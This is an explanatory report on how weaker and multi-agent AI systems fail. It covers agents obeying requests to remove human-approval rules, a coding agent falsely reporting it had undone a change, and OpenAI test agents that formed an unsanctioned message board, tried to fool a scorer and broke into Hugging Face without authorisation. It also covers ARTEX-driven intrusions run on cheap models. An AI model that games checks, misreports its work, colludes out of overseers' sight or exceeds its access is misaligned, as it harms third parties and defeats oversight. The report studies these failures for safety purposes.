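| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.3 | 52.1% | 13.7% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.8 | 57.2% | 13.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.8 | 39.6% | 14.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.1 | 55.4% | 13.1% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2 | 38.8% | 23.6% | 29.5% |

Leaving out a tool call was the most common failure for all six models. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the weaker models, failed in much the same way as the strongest ones, and only DeepSeek chose the wrong tool much more often than the rest. DeepSeek, which is weaker than Opus 4.5, got the tool calls wrong in about 27% of tasks, compared with 18% for Opus. It left out calls in roughly 10% of all tasks and Opus in 8%, so most of the difference came from other mistakes.

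An omission can be hard to notice. If an agent books a meeting without checking for conflicts, the booking looks normal until two people turn up for the same slot. A model that fails mostly by omission may therefore seem more reliable than it is, which is a problem for the assumption that people notice when weak systems fail.

*Boiling the Frog* tested how agents respond to unsafe requests that come up during ordinary work. In a typical scenario, a simulated user asks for a few harmless edits to company files, mentions a deadline, and then asks the agent to remove the rule that a person must approve each software release. Bisconti and colleagues counted a failure only if the file ended up in an unsafe state. Across nine models, agents failed in 44.4% of 1,403 scored cases. An agent could have a low failure rate just because it did very little, so they also measured how often agents changed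 files when the request was harmless.

| Model | Made the unsafe change | Changed files on harmless turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 87.2% | 93.5% |
| Devstral 2512 | 50.6% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 81.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.8% | 64.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.1% | 91.9% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 65.0% |

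In the table, Haiku 4.5 made the fewest unsafe changes and the two "Lite" models made by far the most. All three are small, cheap models, so a model's size or price is a poor guide to how it will respond. Haiku may have done well partly because it was reluctant to change files at all. GPT-5.3 Codex was almost as safe and much more willing to do so. In OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, its rate of unsafe changes fell to 3.8%, but it also made hardly any harmless changes.

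Models failed 93.3% of the scenarios designed to weaken human control over AI, like the one about release approvals, and even Haiku failed 80%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that developers have focused more on weapons and cyberattacks in safety training. An edit to an approval rule also looks like routine office work, much like the requests Ash and Jarvis accepted.

Unsafe requests succeeded less often on the first turn than after some harmless work. This supports the idea that earlier turns can make a bad request seem normal. But the early and late requests came from different scenarios, so timing may not explain all of the difference.

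### Incidents that programmers reported

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools on the software site GitHub for their paper *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*. They confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary work and rated 326 of them high or critical in severity. Data loss occurred in 170 incidents and security breaches in 101. Over 65% of the incidents happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software.

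One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development project. Claude Code chose a database that cost $375 a month without checking how much data there was, and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

Another developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading coding model in September 2025, to add new code without changing any existing code. It changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer complained, the model claimed to have undone the change, but it hadn't. The false report made the original mistake harder to fix, because the developer had to check the agent's claims as well as its code.

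These reports can't show how often coding agents fail, since people rarely file one when everything works. They are also a poor way to compare how many failures come from the model and how many from the scaffold. Al Hasan and Biswas left out six agent frameworks because most of the reports about them were about the tools, not the models. This was reasonable for their purposes, but it may make model failures look more common relative to scaffold failures than they are.

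### Competence or aims

Bisconti and colleagues distinguish capability failures from safety failures. In a capability failure, the agent can't operate its environment properly. In a safety failure, it can, but it uses that ability to make something unsafe. Neither requires the agent to have a harmful aim of its own. In their tests, a user asks for every unsafe change, so the agent's safety failures come from being too obedient.

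Most of the failures above look like poor competence or misplaced obedience. The agent that chose the expensive database had nothing to gain from it, and the agent that closed the building permit gave in to a user. Clearer instructions also helped in some tests, as one would expect if the agents were confused about what they were allowed to do. Jia and colleagues found that an average of 47.1% of runs were unsafe across twelve models, and that explicit warnings about authority and safety reduced the rate for most kinds of risk. When Naik and colleagues added general safety instructions, DeepSeek's score rose by 5.5 points, while the scores of the three strongest models changed by less than half a point.

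At one point, Ash's behaviour looked more like the pursuit of an aim. When the researcher pressing it for concessions demanded that it delete its entire memory file, it refused, on the grounds that it would cease to exist as a coherent agent. But a few days later it deleted the same file for the false "Chris". If Ash had an aim of preserving itself, a changed display name was enough to override it.

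False reports are harder to explain. Sonnet 4.5 may have lost track of the file, but training may also have rewarded it for claiming success. If training did reward this, making models more competent wouldn't solve the problem, and a more capable model might write false reports that are harder to detect.

Better models should make fewer mistakes of competence, so less capable models should have more accidents on any given task. But people also give better models longer tasks. If the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1% while tasks grow from 100 steps to 1,000, the chance of an error-free run stays at about 37%. Better models might then have accidents just as often, while having more access and working on larger projects.

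An agent's mistakes also limit the harm it could do on purpose. If a harmful plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each one right 95% of the time will complete the plan in about 0.6% of attempts. But a single bad step can cause an accident, so less capable models can cause serious accidents well before they can carry out a long harmful plan, unless a person or a better scaffold makes up for their mistakes.

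## What groups of agents do that single agents do not

One wrong step can spoil a single agent's long plan, but a group can continue from whichever member got the step right. Its members can also have different tools and skills. Some researchers therefore expect general intelligence to appear first in a group of limited agents. Whether groups are that capable depends on how much effort they waste and how many mistakes their members pass to each other.

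### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a general-purpose system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety methods assume that AGI will be a single model that one company builds, tests and then releases. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that it may instead begin as a patchwork, a network of agents that is generally intelligent as a whole although no single agent is.

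One advantage of a group is that an agent can avoid some of its own weaknesses by passing work to a better-suited agent. Models have uneven skills, and one may solve a PhD-level problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Scaffolds add to the unevenness, because a scaffold built for one field often makes an agent worse in others.

Cost also favours a patchwork of agents. The strongest model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if strong models become much cheaper, specialised ones may still cost slightly less. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a market of many limited agents, with software that sends each task to a suitable one.

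The agents also need a way to find and understand one another. Shared standards now exist for this, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which handles messages between agents. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

In one example, four agents produce a financial report together, though none of them can do financial analysis alone. Agent A has Agent B search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D runs code to analyse the trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

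But this is true only because the example divides the tools among the agents. A single agent with a search engine, a document reader and a way to run code could do all four jobs. A group matters more if it can do something that even a well-equipped single agent can't.

The hypothesis also covers strong models. Tomašev and colleagues assume "sub-AGI" agents, and they count every model so far as sub-AGI, including the strongest. Only their point about cost favours less capable models.

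### Why it might go unnoticed

A company can test a model before releasing it, but a patchwork has no release before which someone could test the whole. Its agents may have different owners, each of whom has tested only their own agent. The network's abilities could grow slowly as more agents join, or jump when somebody adds a better orchestrator (the program or agent that decides which agent does what), which would release an overhang across the whole network. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork might form without an orchestrator if agents find and hire one another directly.

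They suggest watching for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities. Monitors could also look for a stable cluster of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. If this general ability emerges gradually, no single threshold will identify it, so monitors would have to follow trends.

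This would be difficult. The monitors would need to know what each agent can do alone, and the elicitation gap makes that uncertain even for one model. There are also far too many possible groups to test. Among *n* agents, the number of groups with at least two members is

2^*n* − *n* − 1

which is already over a million for 20 agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping agents in controlled markets, with verified identities, permanent logs and automatic pauses when activity looks dangerous. That would make monitoring easier, but only for the agents inside the market.

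Like Christiano, they think it helps safety when people can observe a system's parts. Overseers could restrict the messages between agents, so a patchwork might be easier to govern than a single AGI.

### The cost of coordination

Agents in a group spend part of their effort telling each other what they know, and some of that information gets lost. If every agent talks to every other, a group of *n* has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four agents make 6 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. This much communication could cancel the gains from working together. Tomašev and colleagues accept a version of this objection, and say that a patchwork AGI will come later if connecting agents stays expensive.

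*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how much text groups of agents processed when building web applications. The amount per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that, while the total kept growing. This doesn't show that larger groups built worse software.

Groups also fail at their tasks in many ways. Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven popular multi-agent frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). They sorted these into three categories:

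- Poor system design, such as sending a task to the wrong agent.
- Misalignment between agents, which here means bad coordination, such as ignoring what another agent has said.
- Poor verification, such as stopping too early or approving a wrong result.

In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), experts derived the categories by reading the records, and a language model then labelled a larger set of runs.

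Many of these failures also occur in single agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists several, including repeating a step, disobeying the task's instructions and acting against one's own stated reasoning. Only a few of the kinds it lists, such as withholding information from another agent, require at least two agents.

Failures that only happen in groups can be hard to see from the final answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from agents that estimated probabilities together. In one, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

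Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models won't remove all of these failures, since even capable individuals can fail badly in a poorly organised group. Better organisation may not be enough either. An early version of the study tested clearer roles and different orchestration, and *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that these alone were insufficient.

Groups built on weak models can also fail for a more basic reason, when formatting problems leave them with no final answer. *MASLab* (2025) examined one group that ran on Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open-weight model. Such failures made up 53% of its errors on a set of knowledge questions and 57% on a set of maths problems. *MASLab* chose this case because it was an outlier, so these figures are probably higher than usual.

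### When a group does better than one agent

A fair comparison gives the group and the single agent the same tools and the same amount of computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to do this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

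- Independent: the agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator directs the other agents and checks their work.
- Decentralised: all the agents exchange messages and try to agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message each other.

The table shows how much the best and worst kinds of group changed the average score on each benchmark, relative to the single agent.

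| Benchmark | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In financial analysis, the average score rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for a centralised group. Agents in the group could research different aspects of a company in parallel, whereas a single agent worked through them one by one and covered less. This somewhat supports the finance example in *Distributional AGI Safety*.

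The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A centralised group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary. The average score fell from 56.8% for a single agent to 17.0% for independent groups.

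Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower the score when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of a task set. This suggests that weaker models have more to gain from working in groups, since they succeed less often alone. But on the office tasks, decentralised groups did slightly better than single agents, even though single agents scored 62.9%. The statistical model behind the threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in scores.

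The study doesn't settle whether a patchwork would work. Each configuration used one model and one kind of group, and the tools were the same throughout, so the agents had little of the specialisation that Tomašev and colleagues expect. The study does show that adding agents isn't a general way to make a system more capable. On four of the six benchmarks, the best kind of group either beat a single agent by less than 6% or did worse.

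### How errors grow between agents

Kim and colleagues report that independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times, while centralised groups limit this to 4.4 times. The first figure does not mean that an independent group fails 17 times as often as a single agent, which would usually be impossible. A single agent fails about 43% of the Minecraft tasks, and 17 times that is more than 700%.

The figures come from an analysis of the text that agents processed during their runs, and they estimate how much extra work coordination failures create. Kim and colleagues use a separate measure for failed tasks. If *E*_group and *E*_single are the shares of tasks that a group and a single agent fail, the amplification is

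*E*_group / *E*_single

The ratio of a group's failure rate to a single agent's is typically about 1.1 to 1.3, so a group fails roughly 10% to 30% more often. The ratio varies widely between tasks. For independent groups in Minecraft, it is 83.0/43.2, or about 1.9. For centralised groups in financial analysis, it is 36.9/65.1, or about 0.57, so the group removed more errors than it added.

Centralised groups do better on the measure of extra work because the orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. In an independent group, no agent compares the answers. But an orchestrator that runs on the same model as its workers may miss the same mistakes they do.

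### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents that nobody had set up as a group broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Much of what outsiders know comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

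OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of hidden text. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards in its customers' versions. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

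Agents had already left notes for each other on this service during training in May. OpenAI rebuilt it in early July after an outage, which erased the notes, and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next evening, an agent stuck on its task found a new way to leave a message there and asked for ideas. Other agents found the message and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

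Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving their tasks. But they concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check transcripts, so an agent could have received full marks just by submitting the text. The error spread through the group and no agent corrected it, so hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist.

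One agent with a very large computing budget became a coordinator. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it.

The attack grew out of the attempt to fool the scorer. Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs, which could reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details that someone had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read data on Hugging Face's servers that it should not have had access to, and hundreds of agents dropped their other work to join in. A different agent gained control of a server that afternoon, and the group spread from there.

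About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report says that agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process had shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

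The transcripts often include a statement that the attack was outside the task, but it rarely made a difference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The second agent had no more authority than the first. A few agents refused to take part, but in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues searched, no agent tried to alert a person.

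The agents also sometimes coordinated badly. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally impersonated a different agent, and at least 19 agents then posted keys for signing their messages.

### What sharing added

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can never watch the scoring. On the board, agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after they themselves had stopped. A lone agent could not benefit from this even with extra tools, so it is a clearer case of something only a group can do than the financial report is. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely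 to ruin their own chances and left the results for the others.

Sharing also changes the odds on a plan with several difficult steps. Suppose a break-in needs *m* discoveries and each agent has a chance *p* of making any one of them. A lone agent makes all of them with probability *p*^*m*. If *N* agents share everything they find, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery, and its chance of success is

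(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)^*m*

In an invented example, a task requires three discoveries, and an agent's chance *p* of making each one is 1 in 1,000. A lone agent succeeds once in a billion attempts. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1 in 830,000. If they share their discoveries, the chance that the group succeeds is about 34%.

As with repeated attempts, the chances of success must be independent and the successes must be recognisable. The agents must also be able to use one another's discoveries. Nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and their shared mistake about the scorer suggests that their chances were not independent.

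Coordination overhead also matters less for an attack than for ordinary work. Kim and colleagues measured average success with a fixed amount of computation, so wasted effort lowered a group's score. For a break-in, one success can be enough, so it matters little if hundreds of other agents duplicate each other's work, and OpenAI was paying for the computation anyway.

It is less clear that the break-in itself needed a group. Most of the milestones that Wijk and colleagues list are about fooling the scorer, and none is taking control of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's technical report attributes the main chain of intrusions to "an instance" of one model. The board supplied the login details, the reason for attacking and hundreds of participants, but one agent may have done most of the hardest work. Nobody has compared this with a run of the same agents without a board.

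Wijk and colleagues also warn that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because there was far too much text for three people to read in six days. They suspect the model may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

### Causes in the model, the tasks and the system

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes more generally that group failures often have several interacting causes.

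Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The model's behaviour came mainly from its training. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It sometimes received rewards for cheating or tampering with its environment, which made it more likely to do so again. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, became more frequent as training went on. OpenAI thinks the model had generalised from exercises in which collaboration was allowed.

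The tasks gave agents a reason to look for help. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had also given some agents enough computation to keep trying for days, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board.

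The system-level cause was the shared service, which connected agents that OpenAI believed it had separated. The tests also ran without the monitoring that OpenAI uses elsewhere. In later experiments with the same kind of test, OpenAI's production harness and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of as much as 100. This is OpenAI's own figure, and its technical report calls some of the experiments preliminary. Even a reduction of that size might not be enough with so many agents. It took only one agent to start the board, and if the reduction had applied equally to joining it, about 12 agents would still have joined.

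These causes also affected one another, so the incident was not purely a model-level or system-level failure. OpenAI trained the internal model while agents could already leave each other notes on the shared service. The model therefore probably learned a habit partly because of a weakness in the system, and it kept the habit after OpenAI rebuilt the service.

### A group built on a strong model

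The incident supports part of the argument about scaffolded systems. A test of one isolated agent might have revealed the cheating, but not what 1,200 agents would do once they could communicate. The failure began in a laboratory but reached the public, because Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in an experiment. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

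But the group ran mostly on an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly capable and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest public model at the time. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and about 5% on Sol. Sol produced about 10% of the transcripts that mention the board, so its agents may have been less likely to join the attack once they had found it, though both Sol figures are rough. The first known failure of this kind therefore came from models at or near the frontier, which is evidence against the claim that weak models will fail first.

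Using more agents could in principle make up for a weaker model. In the example with three discoveries, reducing each agent's chance of making any one discovery from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the group's chance of making all three from 34% to about 0.14%. Increasing the group from 1,200 agents to 12,000 brings it back to 34%. If the weaker model costs less than a tenth as much to run, the larger group is also cheaper.

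Sharing discoveries works only if a weak agent has some chance of making each one and can use what the others find. The group that *MASLab* examined often failed because its members couldn't keep to a required format, and such agents would get little from a board of 70,000 messages. The agents in the July attack invented their own message formats and learned them from one another. Running the same tasks on a less capable model, with the same kind of shared service, would test this directly, but the test would need much better isolation than OpenAI had in July.

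## Attackers who combine cheap models with attack software

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on one of OpenAI's strongest models, and nobody had told them to attack the company. Within weeks, people were deliberately attacking banks, software suppliers and governments with agents that mostly ran on cheap Chinese models. These attacks are the best real-world evidence so far about the argument's third premise, which is that less capable models are cheaper, more widespread and less guarded, so more systems with real access run on them.

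### Attack software without a model

ARTEX is a scaffold for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system they own or have permission to attack, to find its weaknesses. The operator names a target and an objective in ordinary language. ARTEX divides the objective into smaller tasks, and several agents carry them out using existing security tools. ARTEX has no model of its own (Shivam, 2026, *ARTEX explained*), so the operator connects it to an outside one, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models or the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi.

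A developer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub on 26 July 2026. The developer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, while denying any part in the attacks. By then, other users had copied it more than 12,000 times, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

Nobody knows how many attackers use ARTEX. In early November, the security company Check Point counted 1,608 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. The internet-scanning company Censys counted 1,465, but about 650 of those were in two blocks of identical machines, leaving roughly 815 that look distinct, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026). Some panels presumably belong to people testing their own systems, and firewalls probably hide many others from these scans.

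### What the attackers took

The FBI published a warning about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that attackers had used it since at least August, in some cases gaining privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. The best-documented campaigns took place in late September and October.

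The first attack hit seven South Korean financial firms, including three of the country's largest banks, and took personal data of about 67,000 people. The data included names, resident registration numbers, incomes and loan limits, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). The attackers avoided the banks' core networks and tried less protected systems, such as those for employees and loan agents. The financial regulator saw no sign that they had taken data that could be used directly to make unauthorised payments, but warned that fraudsters might use the stolen data to deceive customers. The security company CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one person in China, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

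The most widely quoted figure, more than 2,250 organisations, comes from an attack on ConnectWise, which supplies IT management and backup software. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and describes as aligned with the Chinese state used credentials stolen from ConnectWise to sign in to its customers' Microsoft 365 systems. Reports differ on how many organisations the group accessed. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the FBI notice says the attack "enabled access" to all 2,250, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) says the notice refers to attempted sign-ins. Microsoft's blog post also says "attempt" and adds that most of the group's targeting failed, as The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) points out.

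The security firm Huntress saw sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 customers, and the sign-ins succeeded at more than 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. So 2,250 is probably the number of targets, and the number of victims is at least 300. How much the AI contributed to the scale of the attack is also unclear. The attackers went through the customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which looked to Huntress like an ordinary script working from a list. One set of stolen credentials may explain the scale better than anything the agents did.

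A third campaign began on 17 October. A group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China used a single ARTEX installation against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries and US defence companies. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 of the organisations, including cases in which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence. It confirmed that the attackers took further action inside the networks of nine. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person at a keyboard typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could send more than 1,500.

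By late November, Microsoft had seen Chinese and North Korean state groups using ARTEX. US officials also suspected that it was used to breach unclassified systems at the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* reports that the European Commission had to take two staff applications offline after another attack.

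These campaigns harmed people who never agreed to take part in an experiment, and they did much more harm than the three deletions by coding and office agents. Nearly all of the harm was stolen data and unauthorised access, and none of the campaigns came close to causing a catastrophe.

### Why cheap models were enough

The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common in the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash family dominated. It attributed their use to their capability, their relatively low cost and their lack of observable guardrails when an operator presents the work as penetration testing.

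DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the main model used in the attacks on the South Korean firms, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). In September 2026, VentureBeat's *Better than DeepSeek* reported that it scored 39 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first that month, with a score of 58. V4.1 Flash is therefore clearly less capable, though a weak model of late 2026 may still be as good as a leading one from about a year earlier.

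Check Point's study gives the most direct evidence on guardrails. Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left their databases open, so it could read the operators' instructions and see which models they used. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that operators had set up American models on three of the ten. The only time Check Point saw a model's guardrails intervene, the operator was using Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. As we would expect from the premise, the strong model's safeguards worked and the attacker moved to a weaker one.

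Ten installations are a small sample, and a biased one, because all ten operators had failed to secure their own servers. More careful attackers may choose different models. But the pattern doesn't seem to be limited to careless amateurs, because Vapor Panda also ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek, alongside a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

Attackers also used the stronger American models for parts of the work. The attacker in the South Korean case asked Claude to help find groups on the messaging service Telegram where the stolen data could be sold. The "penetration testing" excuse isn't specific to Chinese models either. A security test and a real attack can consist of the same commands, so the prompt may not show which one it is. The same problem arises when a harmful job is split into harmless parts.

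Cost matters because these agents process so much text. Two ARTEX installations spent about two weeks attacking ten services that sign unofficial iPhone apps, trying to steal signing certificates. They processed about 36 billion tokens (word fragments), which Check Point estimates cost $700 to $1,500, or 2 to 4 cents per million tokens. The operator got three usable certificates. The same amount of text would have cost $7,000 to $15,000 with a model ten times as expensive per token. A stronger model might have needed less text, but at that price it would have had to use a tenth as much to match the original cost.

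Some attackers made other people pay for their AI models. Amazon described a campaign from 3 October to 5 November in which ARTEX agents stole the keys that companies use to pay for AI models, checked that the keys worked and pooled them to pay for further attacks. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* also reports Amazon's caution that the agents didn't necessarily breach every target in their records. Attackers who pay with stolen keys have less reason to choose cheap models, so cheap models could become less common in attacks if this method spreads.

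The FBI also warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks. The known cases support this less well than they support the points about cost and guardrails. Vapor Panda has been active since 2021 and was already skilled. In October, South Korean police arrested the alleged leader of a gang that had stolen 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations. He had taught himself to hack but had also worked in penetration testing, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. The thefts began in September 2025, ten months before ARTEX existed, so it can account for only the later ones, although some summaries, including iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), say the gang mostly used ARTEX. Police say the leader began using generative AI extensively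 in August 2026, and that this greatly increased the scale of the thefts.

### GTG-1002, a year earlier

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in only a few cases. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. The attackers had told Claude it was helping a cybersecurity firm with defensive tests.

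Anthropic's report on the campaign says Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work. The attackers had to check its claims, which slowed them down. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its maximum risk score of 100, although GTG-1002 had used only about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. It differed from them in how an agent linked the stages of the attack. Anthropic expects the scaffold to become the main difference between attackers. ARTEX fits this expectation because it gave anyone with a model and a server a ready-made scaffold, whereas GTG-1002 had to build its own.

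Other scaffolds may not work as well as ARTEX. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran DeepSeek in an open agent framework called Hermes Agent. The agent found targets and started attacks without human help, but the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work. ARTEX may have worked better because it was designed for attacks, but the operators and targets also differed, so the scaffold may not explain the difference.

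### One success among many attempts

A model that is too unreliable for office work may still be good enough for crime. An office worker who gives an agent a long task usually needs every step to be right, while an attacker with hundreds of targets needs only one success, as long as the agent can recognise it.

Who pays for the failures matters as well. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p*. A success is worth *V* to the person running the agent, a failure costs that person *L*, and each attempt costs *c*. On average, an attempt pays if

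*pV* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*

which is the same as

*p* > (*L* + *c*)/(*V* + *L*)

Suppose *V* is $100 and *c* is $1. If each failure costs an ordinary user $50 to clean up, the agent has to succeed at least 34% of the time to break even. An attacker's failures damage somebody else's system, so *L* may be close to zero, and a success rate of about 1% is then enough.

Check Point's cases show similar success rates. The agents that attacked the app-signing services took more than 300 certificates with their passwords, and three of them, or about 1%, passed every check. In another campaign, an operator used agents to attack 13 websites linked to the trade in accounts for Chinese mobile games. After about five days, they had more than 190,000 sets of login data for one game. In a sample, about 3.3% still worked, which suggests around 6,000 usable sets, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka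 otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). An office assistant that was wrong 97% of the time would be worthless, but these agents could test what they had stolen and discard whatever didn't work.

The advantage disappeared when the agents couldn't recognise a success. A third operator told agents to steal cryptocurrency and gave them 292 objectives. They produced 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings, including serious weaknesses. Some reported successful thefts because a website's software had returned the word "success", but the operator's wallet stayed empty. GTG-1002 had the same problem with Claude's invented findings, but its operators checked the claims, whereas this operator left the agents unsupervised.

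Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 attempts to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations, and none of them worked either. It succeeded at ConnectWise's customers by using the stolen credentials.

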